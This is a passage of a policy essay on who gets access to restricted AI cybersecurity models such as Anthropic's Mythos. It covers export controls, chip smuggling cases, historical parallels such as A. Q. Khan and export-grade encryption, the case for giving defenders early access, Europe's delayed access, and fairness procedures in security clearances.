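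US law takes individuals' nationality into account through the deemed export rule. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, the law treats the release as an export to that person's country. For example, if an engineer in Texas wants to explain a controlled process to an Indian colleague, the conversation requires a license if sending the technology to India would require one.

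The rule does not apply to published information or to most basic research, and people with permanent residence or asylum in the US do not count as foreign persons. Two Chinese engineers with the same skills and the same relatives in Shanghai can therefore have different access if only one has a green card.

Even the definition of nationality varies between departments. The Commerce Department, which controls dual-use technology, uses a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence. The State Department, which controls weapons technology, counts every citizenship the person holds or has ever held. So if an engineer was born in Iran and became Canadian, the Commerce Department treats them as Canadian, while the State Department also treats them as Iranian. The employer applies for the license, so the engineer is not a party to the decision.

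In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied this approach to AI models. It required a license before any foreign person, including foreign members of Anthropic's own staff, could use Mythos or Fable (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). According to Hoefer's *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (2026), Anthropic had no reliable way to screen users by nationality and disabled both models for everyone.

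### Three tiers of countries

For goods, the Commerce Department sorts countries into lettered groups. Group D contains countries of concern, divided into numbered subgroups by the reason for concern. D:5 covers countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Exporters can skip the license application if they meet the conditions of a "license exception", and many of these exceptions depend on the country group.

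The department's Bureau of Industry and Security extended this idea to the whole world in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a license to send advanced AI chips to any country. It also covered the weights of the most advanced closed models. The bureau argued that "there is risk even when the end user is a validated entity" in an allied country with strong export controls. Vetting the buyer or having a friendly government made a license easier to get but did not remove the need for one.

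Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* sets out how the bureau planned to review applications, and CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025) reproduces the list of favored countries. For chips, the tiers worked roughly like this:

| Tier | Countries | Chip exports |
|---|---|---|
| First | The United States and 18 partners, including Japan, Taiwan, the UK and ten EU members | Presumption of approval, with a license exception for many buyers |
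| Second | Most of the world, including 17 EU members | Depended on whether the country had used up its quota |
| Third | Arms-embargoed countries and Macau | Presumption of denial |

A second-tier country could buy about 50,000 chips, with an option to double that, according to Polskie Radio's *U.S. AI chip export curbs place Poland in ‘second tier’* (2025). The broadcaster grouped Poland with Mongolia and Nigeria in its headline.

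eCFR's *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)* shows that even a buyer in a first-tier country lost the exception if its headquarters or ultimate parent company was outside the first tier. For example, a Polish-owned data center in Berlin would have needed a license, while a German-owned one there would not.

European officials objected to the rule at once. The European Commission's *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* called the EU an economic opportunity for the United States, "not a security risk". The European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025) records members' complaint that the rule divided the EU's single market. In *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits*, the Polish Institute of International Affairs expected the rule to slow Polish data centers and cause tension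 between EU member states.

The analyst Antonia Hmaidi told Euronews (2025) that the choice of European countries was "baffling". She thought Washington might have picked those more advanced in AI, and called this short-sighted because a country like Portugal, which did not yet want big data centers, might want them in five years. If she is right about Portugal, the quota would not have constrained it at first. Part of the complaint was that such a country had been classed as less trustworthy than its neighbors without a convincing reason.

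In May 2025, two days before companies were due to start complying, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) cited the burden on American companies and the damage to relations with dozens of "second-tier" countries. Since companies never had to comply with the rule, there is no way to know whether it would have reduced smuggling.

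### The rule that replaced it

The formal repeal came 18 months later, in November 2026, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which also introduced new controls. The rule requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because the bureau sees an unacceptable risk that buyers there will divert them. Companies based in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports. An American cloud company in Malaysia can therefore get chips without a license, while a Malaysian competitor needs one.

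AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026) reports that Singapore's government said it was studying the details. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) criticizes the rule for grouping Brazil with four Southeast Asian trading hubs without explaining why. The newsletter guesses that the reason is a project under construction at the port of Pecém.

The new rule is better targeted than the old one in some ways. It names five countries instead of more than a hundred, and the bureau has given governments a reason to police evasion by threatening further restrictions on those that tolerate it. The rule also covers remote use, which border checks miss because a company can use chips over the internet without importing them. The bureau now requires a license for chips going to any data center that rents a large amount of computing power to companies based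 in China or other arms-embargoed countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold, which is equivalent to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

But it still relies on headquarters as a sign of trustworthiness, which can be misleading. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) cites a CBS News investigation that found some US-based companies with Chinese owners had leased or resold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia. A sale inside the United States is not normally an export, so such a company may face no license check when it buys the chips.

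### A. Q. Khan and the contractor

Perhaps the most damaging leak from a vetted workplace happened in the Netherlands in the 1970s. In 1972 the Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan joined FDO, an Amsterdam engineering firm. FDO was a subcontractor to the Dutch partner in Urenco, a British, Dutch and German company that enriches uranium with centrifuges. Khan had clearance only for less sensitive work, but in 1974 he spent 16 days at the enrichment plant in Almelo, helping to translate secret German centrifuge designs.

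He returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 with designs and the names of suppliers, and became a central figure in its nuclear weapons program. His network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

Khan was who he claimed to be, and he had the job and skills he claimed. By most accounts he first offered his help to Pakistan's prime minister in 1974, after India's nuclear test that May. If so, he may not yet have had a plan for vetting to discover when he was vetted in 1972. The limits on his access might still have worked if his employer and the plant had enforced them.

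His case is also a good argument for using nationality. A strict rule against showing the designs to anyone from outside the three partner countries would have kept him from seeing them. It would not have stopped his suppliers, though, many of whom were European engineers and businessmen.

### Weaker encryption for foreigners

In the 1990s the US government limited the strength of the encryption that companies could export. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, therefore offered Americans a version with 128-bit keys and foreigners one with 40-bit keys. Each additional bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try, so the American version had 2^88 times as many possible keys. In 1995 a French researcher broke a message encrypted with a 40-bit key in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few larger computers.

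The limits did not keep strong encryption inside the country. Phil Zimmermann's encryption program PGP leaked abroad over the internet soon after its release in 1991. Foreign developers also wrote their own encryption programs, which was diffusion rather than leakage. By 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. The government dropped most of the limits in 2000.

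The weak encryption stayed in use much longer, because many web servers kept supporting it for old foreign browsers. In 2015 researchers disclosed an attack called FREAK, in which an attacker who controls part of the connection alters the browser's opening message to request export-grade encryption. The server replies with a weak 512-bit key, which many browsers accepted because of a flaw. The attacker then breaks the key and can read or change the traffic. Breaking the key took several hours and about $100 of rented computing at the time.

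When the researchers disclosed the attack, more than a third of servers with browser-trusted certificates were vulnerable. One hosted the US National Security Agency's website. A second attack that year, Logjam, exploited a different kind of export-grade key.

An encryption restriction meant for foreigners ended up exposing Americans as well, 15 years after it had stopped serving any purpose, because hardly anyone had removed the switch to weaker encryption when the policy changed. The parallel with AI tiers is loose, since being switched to a weaker AI model does not by itself expose anyone's data. But both designs put two levels of capability in one system and depend on the switch between them.

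### AI chip smuggling

The recent record on AI chips is worse than the one on encryption in an important respect, since chips have to be physically shipped and should therefore be easier to control.

In October 2025 Alan Hao Hsu and his Houston company pleaded guilty to smuggling. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* reports that between October 2024 and May 2025 he and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. They falsified the shipping papers and received more than $50 million in funding from China. In a related case, prosecutors allege that workers in US warehouses replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a made-up company called SANDKYAN.

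A larger case involves servers made by the American company Super Micro, which is not a defendant. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 while posing as their final user. It also alleges that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025.

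The manufacturer and the US government tried to check where the servers were. According to the indictment, the conspirators filled a warehouse with thousands of non-working replicas for the manufacturer's auditors. EconoTimes reports that the company's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers in August 2025. Before a government inspection in December, a security camera filmed a broker, Willy Sun, and others using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto the replicas.

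AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that Sun has pleaded guilty to four counts. Wally Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, denies the charges, and a third defendant is at large. In October 2026 prosecutors charged another man, Greg Lui of California, with smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China through third countries, according to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). Lui has not been convicted.

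These sums shouldn't be added up, because some cover purchases, others cover shipments, and some include failed attempts. They also cover only the cases that investigators found, so they show that the amounts are large but not what share of restricted chips leaks.

The Department of Justice gives the citizenship of five defendants in the Houston and Super Micro cases. One is American, two are Taiwanese, one is Canadian and one is Chinese. Four of the five are therefore citizens of countries that the AI Diffusion Rule put in its first tier. Nationality could still be a useful test. If the law bars Chinese buyers, smugglers will look for people who can pass, so even a test that stopped many others would leave a record like this. Nationality also helped officials predict who wanted the chips, which did go to China, but it was much less useful for predicting who would pass them on.

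The Bureau of Industry and Security changed the restriction in January 2026 and now considers exports of chips such as the H200 to China case by case, subject to conditions. A seller can apply for permission to ship some of the same types of chips that Hsu smuggled. For any chips the bureau would have approved, the main effect of his crime was that China got them early and without the conditions.

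## Who gets the strongest tools and who is left exposed

Even a company that vetted applicants perfectly would have to decide which honest ones to help first. Project Glasswing prioritized large American technology companies. The usual defense is that attackers will soon have similar tools, so giving the right defenders early access protects everyone, including people who never get the tools themselves.

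### The argument for favoring defenders

This approach goes by the name "differential access". The argument for it has four premises:

1. Defenders gain more from the tool than attackers do.
2. The provider can identify the defenders worth favoring.
3. Early access shortens the period in which attackers have strong tools and defenders have not yet fixed the flaws.
4. The benefits reach people without access, mainly as patches (updates that fix flaws).

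A provider can promote a low-risk tool to everyone, manage access to a riskier one, and deny the riskiest to all but a few. It can also combine these approaches in different schemes:

- Start-ups and established vendors get early access and financial help to build security products for critical infrastructure.
- Many vetted researchers get dual-use capabilities, such as writing exploits, and use them under monitoring to make open-source software safer.
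- A small group of "keystone" defenders, whose products many others rely on, uses the model to find flaws and detect threats.
- The developer or a government keeps the most dangerous system to itself and uses it to run test attacks for other organizations.

Glasswing was closest to the keystone scheme, and the Cyber Verification Program is closer to the scheme for researchers. In the testing scheme, the organization that benefits never gets access to the model, so a hospital could get some of the protection and could leak only its own test results.

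### Whether defenders gain more than attackers

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors threats to the EU's financial system, expects attackers to have a decisive advantage in the short to medium term and defenders to gain the advantage only later (*Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective*, 2026). An attacker can use a new model the day it arrives, while a bank has to test every change, keep its payment systems running, wait for its suppliers and maintain old systems that were never built with security in mind. The board had little data on real attacks, so it based this forecast on how banks work.

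If the board is right, the first premise is false for a tool that everyone has. But that strengthens the case for restriction, because it is a reason to keep the tool from attackers. The argument for unequal access needs only the weaker premise that defenders who get the tool first can fix enough to outweigh the risk of leaks.

Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic. That was more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla owns the code, employs people to fix it and can send updates to its users, a combination few organizations have.

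### Which defenders to favor

Vetting is easiest when a software maker wants to scan its own product, because the purpose is plain and the maker would suffer from a leak. Deciding which defenders matter most is harder. A provider could consider how much other people depend on an organization and how well the organization can use and guard the model, but an organization often meets only one of these criteria. A big cloud company meets both. A rural hospital is vital to its patients but may have no security staff. A volunteer may maintain code that millions of devices use but have no company network to inspect.

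If a provider picks only organizations that do well on both, it gives the best tools to those that are already best protected. Choosing Microsoft or the Linux Foundation is easy to defend because other people run their software. Choosing JPMorganChase, the only bank among the named launch partners, is harder to defend because a bank that scans its own systems mainly protects itself and its customers. Other banks benefit if a bank that large keeps operating, but they don't get a patch from it.

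### Early access and the time it takes to fix things

In May, Anthropic justified early access by saying that other companies would soon have equally capable models. Based on AISI's measurements, the head start over open models is roughly four to seven months.

How well defenders use the time depends mostly on how fast they fix flaws. Anthropic acknowledges that the slow part used to be finding flaws and is now verifying, reporting and patching them. Several open-source maintainers asked the company to slow down its reports because they needed more time to write patches.

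Patches can also reveal the flaws they fix, because an attacker can compare the old code with the new. The ESRB says current models can reportedly turn a patch into a working attack in much less than a day, a task that used to take weeks. Anyone who installs the update late is then exposed to a flaw that attackers might not otherwise have known about.

### How many flaws got fixed

There are two sets of numbers, and they measure different things. The partners count flaws in their own software and in code they use. After a month, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. Their later count of 129,000 covers all severities.

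Anthropic keeps the other set, which covers its own scans of open-source software. Coopersmith (2026) copied the first figures to a security mailing list in May, in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November figures.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by Claude models, before human review | 23,019 | 37,966 |
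| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, but the number without one tripled. In May Anthropic could fairly say it was too early to judge, because maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public. That 90-day period explains less of the November figure. Even if all 629 patches had fixed flaws reported by 22 May, about 60% of the flaws reported by then would still have had no known patch more than five months later. This bound is rough because Anthropic has since removed duplicates from its totals, and because some patches that maintainers release without an announcement are missing from the count.

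Some of the flaws that Claude flags are not real. Six outside security firms reviewed 6,376 of the November candidates and confirmed 94%. The confirmed flaws include duplicates and some that a maintainer is unlikely to fix, for example because attackers can't normally reach the code. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without this independent check, in some cases because the maintainers asked to receive them directly.

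The firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws, but only 1,862 reports had gone through them. Duplicates account for some of the difference, but Anthropic says many confirmed flaws are still unreported because it lacks the capacity. Until those flaws are reported, Anthropic and its contractors know about them while the software's maintainers do not.

Outsiders have questioned Anthropic's numbers for Project Glasswing. The security expert Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found "something fishy about the data" and called Anthropic's refusal to release details a big problem. About five months into the project, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared Anthropic's dashboard with its ledger of individual findings. The dashboard showed 421 patched flaws, while the ledger showed 202. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers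 rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical and the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data and has a commercial interest in the subject, but the comparison uses Anthropic's own records.

Anthropic has corrected some of this. Its *About this dashboard* (2026) says three totals fell between October and November because many reported findings turned out to be duplicates of each other. The ledger also contains a hash of each finding, a digital fingerprint that lets anyone check that Anthropic has not altered the details. A hash can't show that a flaw is serious, though, and it doesn't help verify the partners' figures.

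Not all software is patched as slowly as open-source code. In three weeks, companies using Claude Security, Anthropic's code-scanning product, patched more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic attributes the speed largely to the companies fixing their own code. The product was then running on Claude Opus 4.7, a generally available model weaker than Mythos. For these companies, having staff who could fix the flaws seems to have mattered more than having the strongest model.

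Epoch AI found a spike in public vulnerability reports from 21 well-known organizations, including Microsoft, Apple and Mozilla, and attributes at least part of it to flaws becoming easier to find. These organizations' updates reach huge numbers of people, so it is reasonable to say that "everyone benefits" when Mozilla fixes Firefox. That claim is much less accurate for open-source code that depends on volunteers, and it is wrong for software that one organization wrote for itself, because nobody else's scan will find the flaws in it.

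### Sharing what the partners learned

Partners can also help outsiders by telling them about threats, but at first their agreements with Anthropic limited this. On 18 May the Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic would let partners share their findings with other organizations. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, had asked the company to reconsider its nondisclosure terms. In a statement quoted by Becker's Hospital Review, Anthropic said that partners had asked for confidentiality at the outset and that it had since adapted the terms so important information could spread beyond the program.

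The original terms had decent reasons behind them. A company would be less willing to scan its products if another partner could publicize the flaws, and attackers could use a list of unpatched flaws. But for the first six weeks, a partner that discovered something useful to a hospital might not have been free to share it. The new terms allow partners to share what they find but do not require it, and a warning will not help a hospital that has no one to act on it.

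### Missing a benefit and being made less safe

People left out of a tier may complain that others got a benefit they didn't or, more seriously, that they are less safe than if nobody had had the tool. Pointing to the total number of flaws fixed is a weaker answer to the second complaint, because the people who bear the risk may not be the ones who gain.

Patches can leave slow organizations exposed. Suppose attackers need one day to turn a patch into a working attack, and a hospital needs 30 days to install the patch. The hospital is exposed for 29 days. Now suppose the defenders had never found the flaw, and attackers had a probability *q* of finding it themselves. If they found it, suppose they would have used it for 180 days before anyone noticed and released a patch, and the hospital would again have taken 30 days to install the patch. The hospital's expected exposure would then have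 been 210 × *q* days.

The hospital benefits from the early discovery if 210 × *q* is more than 29, so *q* must be above about 14%. For an organization that installs patches within a week, *q* only has to be above about 3%. The numbers are invented, but the pattern should hold more generally. The slower an organization is to patch, the more likely it must be that attackers would have found the flaw anyway for the early discovery to help. The real thresholds are probably higher, because a published patch can alert every attacker at once, while only one group may be using a secret flaw.

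As attackers get better models, *q* rises and early discovery becomes more beneficial, even for slow organizations. So the harm is probably concentrated in obscure flaws that only the strongest models can find, during the months when only defenders have those models, which is also when restricted access is supposed to do the most good.

Outsiders could become less safe in other ways too. If the best-known companies get harder to break into, criminals may turn to easier targets. Volunteer maintainers busy with thousands of AI-generated reports have less time for everything else. No one has measured either effect well yet.

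### Europe's wait for Mythos

All eleven outside organizations that Anthropic named at the April launch were American. Britain's AISI had tested the model, and the US National Security Agency was using it, but no EU government had access.

Two officials at Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, made separate complaints about access to Anthropic's Mythos. Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026) reports that its president, Joachim Nagel, told a conference in Rome on 21 April that "all relevant institutions should have access to such technology to avoid competitive distortions". He also wanted to prevent misuse. Its chief banking supervisor, Michael Theurer, was more worried about security. In a Reuters interview summarized in it-daily's *Bundesbank pushes EU to demand access to Anthropic's Mythos*, he urged the European Commission and governments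 to get access from Anthropic or the Trump administration.

Anthropic wanted to admit about 70 more organizations, but the White House objected. Two articles in The Next Web give different reasons. *Europe's finance ministers are about to discuss an AI model* says officials feared that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve so many users without compromising the government's own access. The later *Europe's finance chiefs want Mythos access to defend their banks* cites misuse and a lack of suitable facilities and monitoring.

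The Eurogroup, the finance ministers of the euro countries, discussed the model on 4 May and reached no agreement on access. Before the meeting, a senior EU official said that governments were only hearing rumors about what the model could do. Anthropic had privately told officials that European access would come "soon".

Two days later a committee of the European Parliament debated the risks. Anthropic did not attend, citing short notice. Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models* reports that Anna Stürgkh, an Austrian member, warned of large-scale attacks on hospitals and banks. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member from the same liberal group, thought most of the risk came from outdated software and wanted guidance to help companies get rid of it. Lucilla Sioli, who runs the EU's AI Office, said that from 2 August the Commission could request access to models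 for evaluation and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover.

By 11 May, the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic without getting Mythos. That day, OpenAI executive George Osborne, a former British finance minister, offered the Commission access to OpenAI's own restricted cybersecurity model, which the company said it would also share with European businesses and governments. *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026) quotes Osborne as saying that AI labs "shouldn’t be the sole arbiters of cyber safety".

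Members of the Parliament were angry. Stéphanie Yon-Courtin of France insisted that the EU "must have access to Mythos on equal terms", and 30 members from six political groups wrote to the Commission asking that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, get access to the model. Harry Law, a researcher at Cambridge, defended Anthropic's caution, suggesting that the company might be trying to limit leaks and use only the best testers. He noted that AISI had a track record, while the EU's AI Office was "an unknown quantity".

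At the end of May, Anthropic offered ENISA a place in Glasswing. Some reports in June said the agency already had access, but the two sides were still negotiating. According to Heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos*, one open question was how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems when European bodies used the model. To catch misuse, a provider needs some view of how people use its model, but an EU agency has good reason not to let an American company watch it search for vulnerabilities in European networks.

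Then, in June, a US export order cut off foreign users altogether. The European Parliament's liberal group condemned the decision, and *The suspension of access to Anthropic's frontier AI models* (Aziz-Rohlje, 2026) presents it as another wake-up call for Europe. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, argued that if the EU had to ask permission to see a threat to its own infrastructure, it was merely "queuing". The order ended on 30 June, but Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved American organizations for a time.

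When Anthropic did appear before the parliamentary committee on 14 July, it sent a member of its technical staff instead of the policy chief the committee had invited. White reports in *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty* that the Dutch member Kim van Sparrentak said Anthropic "doesn’t care about Europe". Anthropic's representative, Donny Greenberg, said the company was working with the US government on a framework that would give foreign customers and governments more predictability.

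ENISA began testing Mythos 5 in September, for defensive use only. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* says ENISA did not get the newer Mythos 5.1, and that AISI reportedly did not either. The Commission and ENISA are working on a plan for structured access to advanced models, with a secure testing platform due by the end of 2026.

The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports that ENISA received OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra about a week after its release, but received Mythos five months after its announcement. The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, since the export order caused part of the delay. Still, five months is most of the head start that early access was supposed to provide. ENISA can use its tests to advise European banks, but it can't scan their private code for them, so the banks need their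 own access or a supplier that has it.

### How much Europe lost

European Firefox users got the same fixes as Americans. European banks mainly lost the chance to scan their own systems, as Theurer complained. How much this harmed them is unclear. Hans de Vries of ENISA told the Parliament's committee that companies were already patching flaws successfully with weaker models, according to LaCasse in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. He expected a few painful years but no "doomsday".

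Switzerland's financial regulator, FINMA, warned that immediate, broad access would be a risk because banks' security teams could not cope with everything the model found. *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* (Walker, 2026) lends this some support, reporting that a European Central Bank review in November found deficiencies at 92% of lenders. A bank that is behind on known problems would gain less from a long list of new ones. This is a good reason for some banks to delay access, but it does little to justify someone else imposing the delay.

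### Beyond Europe

Anthropic's expansion in June reached organizations in more than 15 countries. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* repeats a Financial Times list of 14 of them. It includes Japan, South Korea, India, Canada, Australia and much of western Europe, and describes them as countries friendly to the United States. None of the 14 is in Africa or Latin America. Being listed means only that at least one organization in the country got an offer, so the list is little evidence of whether an ordinary Indian bank or hospital has access.

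Poorer countries probably benefit mainly from open-source fixes. One of the flaws on Anthropic's dashboard was in DHIS2, free software that many health ministries in Africa and Asia use to track disease. A ministry can get the fix without joining anything, but someone still has to install it before an attacker works out the flaw from what the fix changed.

Richer countries have a selfish reason to care about this. Banco de España's *Financial stability implications of technological disruption in cyber security* (2026) argues that containing the risk will take close international coordination because firms and institutions are so connected across borders. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, similarly argued against purely national approaches at the end of May, when British banks had not yet arranged access either.

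### Small banks, hospitals and volunteers

The gap between large and small organizations within a country may matter more than the gap between countries. Michelle Bowman, who oversees bank supervision at the US Federal Reserve, said in May that "banks of all sizes" were worried about access to Mythos (Kutler and Weldon, *Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). So small American banks had much the same complaint as German ones.

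Security software, specialist staff and dealings with regulators also have a minimum cost, however small the bank, so the ESRB expects weaker institutions to carry a disproportionate burden. It suggests that banks extend the industry schemes through which they already share some of this work. That would probably help a small bank more than access to an AI tool it has no staff to use.

Hospitals were largely outside Glasswing in the spring, though health system leaders hoped to join. A rural hospital mostly runs other companies' software and usually can't change the code, so if it used Mythos to find a flaw in a scanner, it would still have to wait for the manufacturer to fix it. It needs the manufacturer to have access to Mythos, and it needs someone to install updates and replace machines that no longer get them. An outside team could also run a test attack to find badly configured systems,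 which patches don't fix.

So exclusion from the tier harms a hospital less than it seems to, but only if someone provides these other things. Otherwise, the hospital faces the faster attacks on unpatched systems with little of the protection. Anthropic began to address this in October with schemes for infrastructure and open-source projects, six months after the first partners got the model.

Open-source maintainers have nearly the opposite problem, since they get the findings whether or not they have the tool. More access would help those who want to check a report or test a fix, but many maintainers mainly lack time. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used download tool curl, received five findings from Mythos. Somebody had to read all five, but according to Garrity, only one was a confirmed vulnerability, while three were false positives and one was an ordinary bug. Through the Open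 Source Security Foundation, Anthropic has funded help with sorting reports, which does more to ease this burden than extra scanning would.

Independent researchers have the clearest complaint about access itself. They have the skills to use Mythos, and many of them work on code that no company pays anyone to check. They also lose out when others search for flaws faster, because the first person to report one usually gets the credit and any reward. They could not apply for Mythos as individuals until October, and then only for the lowest tier.

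### Commercial advantage

Some of Glasswing's first members, such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products and compete with companies that did not get the model. In June, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* described two months of lobbying by organizations that wanted access, and vendors rushing to add the strongest models to their products. A vendor with early access can improve its product before its rivals do and advertise its membership.

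A rival that loses customers this way has a real complaint about competition, but not about safety. Its customers may even be safer if they switch. Nagel's worry about "competitive distortions" is the same kind of complaint, and fixing more flaws does not resolve it.

A provider has a good safety reason to admit security vendors, because each one protects many customers. That reason applies to every vendor that can guard the model equally well. If two vendors have similar customer bases and similar security, admitting only one leaves half of those customers without the benefit. The provider would need another reason to exclude the second, such as a limit on how many users it can monitor.

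Some remedies would reduce safety only slightly. A provider could set a date after which any vendor that meets the same conditions can join, and charge members the normal price once the urgent work is done. It could also ask members to publish the methods they develop. Cisco voluntarily released the specification for its AI security testing system so that other defenders could build something similar with whichever models they had.

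The AI companies also benefit. As Axios notes, selective access lets Anthropic and OpenAI keep dangerous abilities from the public while still selling them, at a time when both were considering IPOs. AISI's tests suggest that the danger was real, and the companies' commercial interest doesn't mean they exaggerated it. But a company that earns money from a restricted product has less reason to end the restriction promptly once other models have caught up.

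## Reasons, delays and appeals in security clearances and AI access

Every restricted tier turns away some people who would have used the access well. Their reaction depends partly on what they lose and, according to research on courts, police and workplaces, partly on how the decision-maker treated them. The US government has been refusing people access to classified information for more than 70 years, and in that time it has had to start giving reasons and hearing appeals. AI companies have taken on few of these duties so far.

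### Why people accept decisions that go against them

In the 1970s the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker ran experiments on how people like to settle disputes. Tyler's *What Is Procedural Justice* explains that Thibaut and Walker distinguished process control, the opportunity to present evidence, from decision control, a say over the result. Participants were often willing to let a neutral judge decide if they could still make their own case.

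In 1980 another psychologist, Gerald Leventhal, proposed six rules that people use to judge whether a procedure is fair:

- Consistency: the decision-maker treats similar people alike and doesn't change the rules from one case to the next.
- Freedom from bias: the decision-maker has no personal stake in the result and no fixed prejudice.
- Accuracy: the decision rests on good information.
- Correctability: someone can reverse a wrong decision.
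- Representation: the people affected get their concerns heard.
- Ethics: the procedure respects ordinary moral standards, for example by avoiding deception and needless invasions of privacy.

Tyler tested these ideas using a 1984 telephone survey of 1,575 randomly chosen Chicago residents, analyzing the answers of the 652 who had recently had contact with the police or the courts. Interviewers asked them how fair the procedure had been and what the officials had done. Seven features were independently associated with a judgment of fairness: how hard the officials tried to be fair, their honesty, their ethical conduct, the chance to present one's side, the quality of the decision, the chance to correct errors, and the absence of bias.

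Consistency with how other people were treated mattered little to Chicago drivers, probably in part because few people know how the police treated anyone else. It may matter more to security researchers, because they compare experiences online.

Interviews like these can't rule out that people who got what they wanted remember the officials more kindly. Experiments are better on this point. In 1990 Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley had an experimenter set work targets for students. Some students could give their views before the experimenter set the target, some only afterwards, when it was too late to change anything, and some not at all. The students who spoke beforehand rated the procedure fairest, but those who spoke afterwards still rated it fairer than those who never spoke.

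Officials can underestimate how much people want a hearing. MacCoun (2005) reports that when New Jersey introduced arbitration for some lawsuits, officials assumed that litigants cared mainly about money and costs, but the number of suits resolved at a hearing went up. MacCoun takes this to mean that people value a fair process even when it is slow or costly and they lose.

### Consent to an unfair result

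The students who spoke too late had no influence, but having a say still made the procedure seem fairer to them. This is also a risk, because an authority can use a respectful procedure to win consent to a result that people ought to reject. MacCoun's subtitle calls procedural fairness a "double-edged sword" for this kind of reason.

An AI company could unintentionally make refused applicants feel better treated while still shutting out the same people. This could happen if it added a courteous appeal form but its reviewers almost never reversed a refusal. Surveys of applicants would not reveal the problem, because applicants would say they were satisfied. The share of appeals that succeed would be more informative, as would an outside check on a sample of the refusals.

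Perceived fairness still matters. Tyler and Mentovich (2023), in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, argue that rules work largely because people are willing to follow them, and that relying on threats can weaken this willingness. A provider that can't watch everything its users do has a practical interest in keeping them willing, which a later section discusses. This is a reason to want a procedure that both is fair and looks fair, though only how fair it looks is easy to measure by asking people.

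### A clearance from application to appeal

An engineer who takes a job with a US defense contractor can't apply for a clearance on her own, so her employer sponsors her. She fills in a long form about her past homes and jobs, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and arrests. Investigators, usually from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), check the records and may interview her and people who know her.

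An adjudicator then compares the results with 13 published guidelines on subjects such as foreign influence, money problems, alcohol, criminal conduct and the handling of protected information. Each lists facts that raise a concern and facts that reduce it. If she is steadily repaying a debt from a medical emergency, it counts against her much less than a gambling debt she left off the form. The adjudicator considers her life as a whole, but must resolve any remaining doubt in favor of national security.

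If the adjudicator is inclined to refuse a clearance, the applicant receives a statement of reasons, which lists each allegation and the guideline it falls under. She has 20 days to admit or deny each allegation in writing, and she can ask for a hearing before an administrative judge at the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals. The government has to produce evidence for any fact she disputes. She can bring a lawyer, call witnesses and question the government's witnesses. She must then persuade the judge that giving her access is clearly consistent with the national interest.

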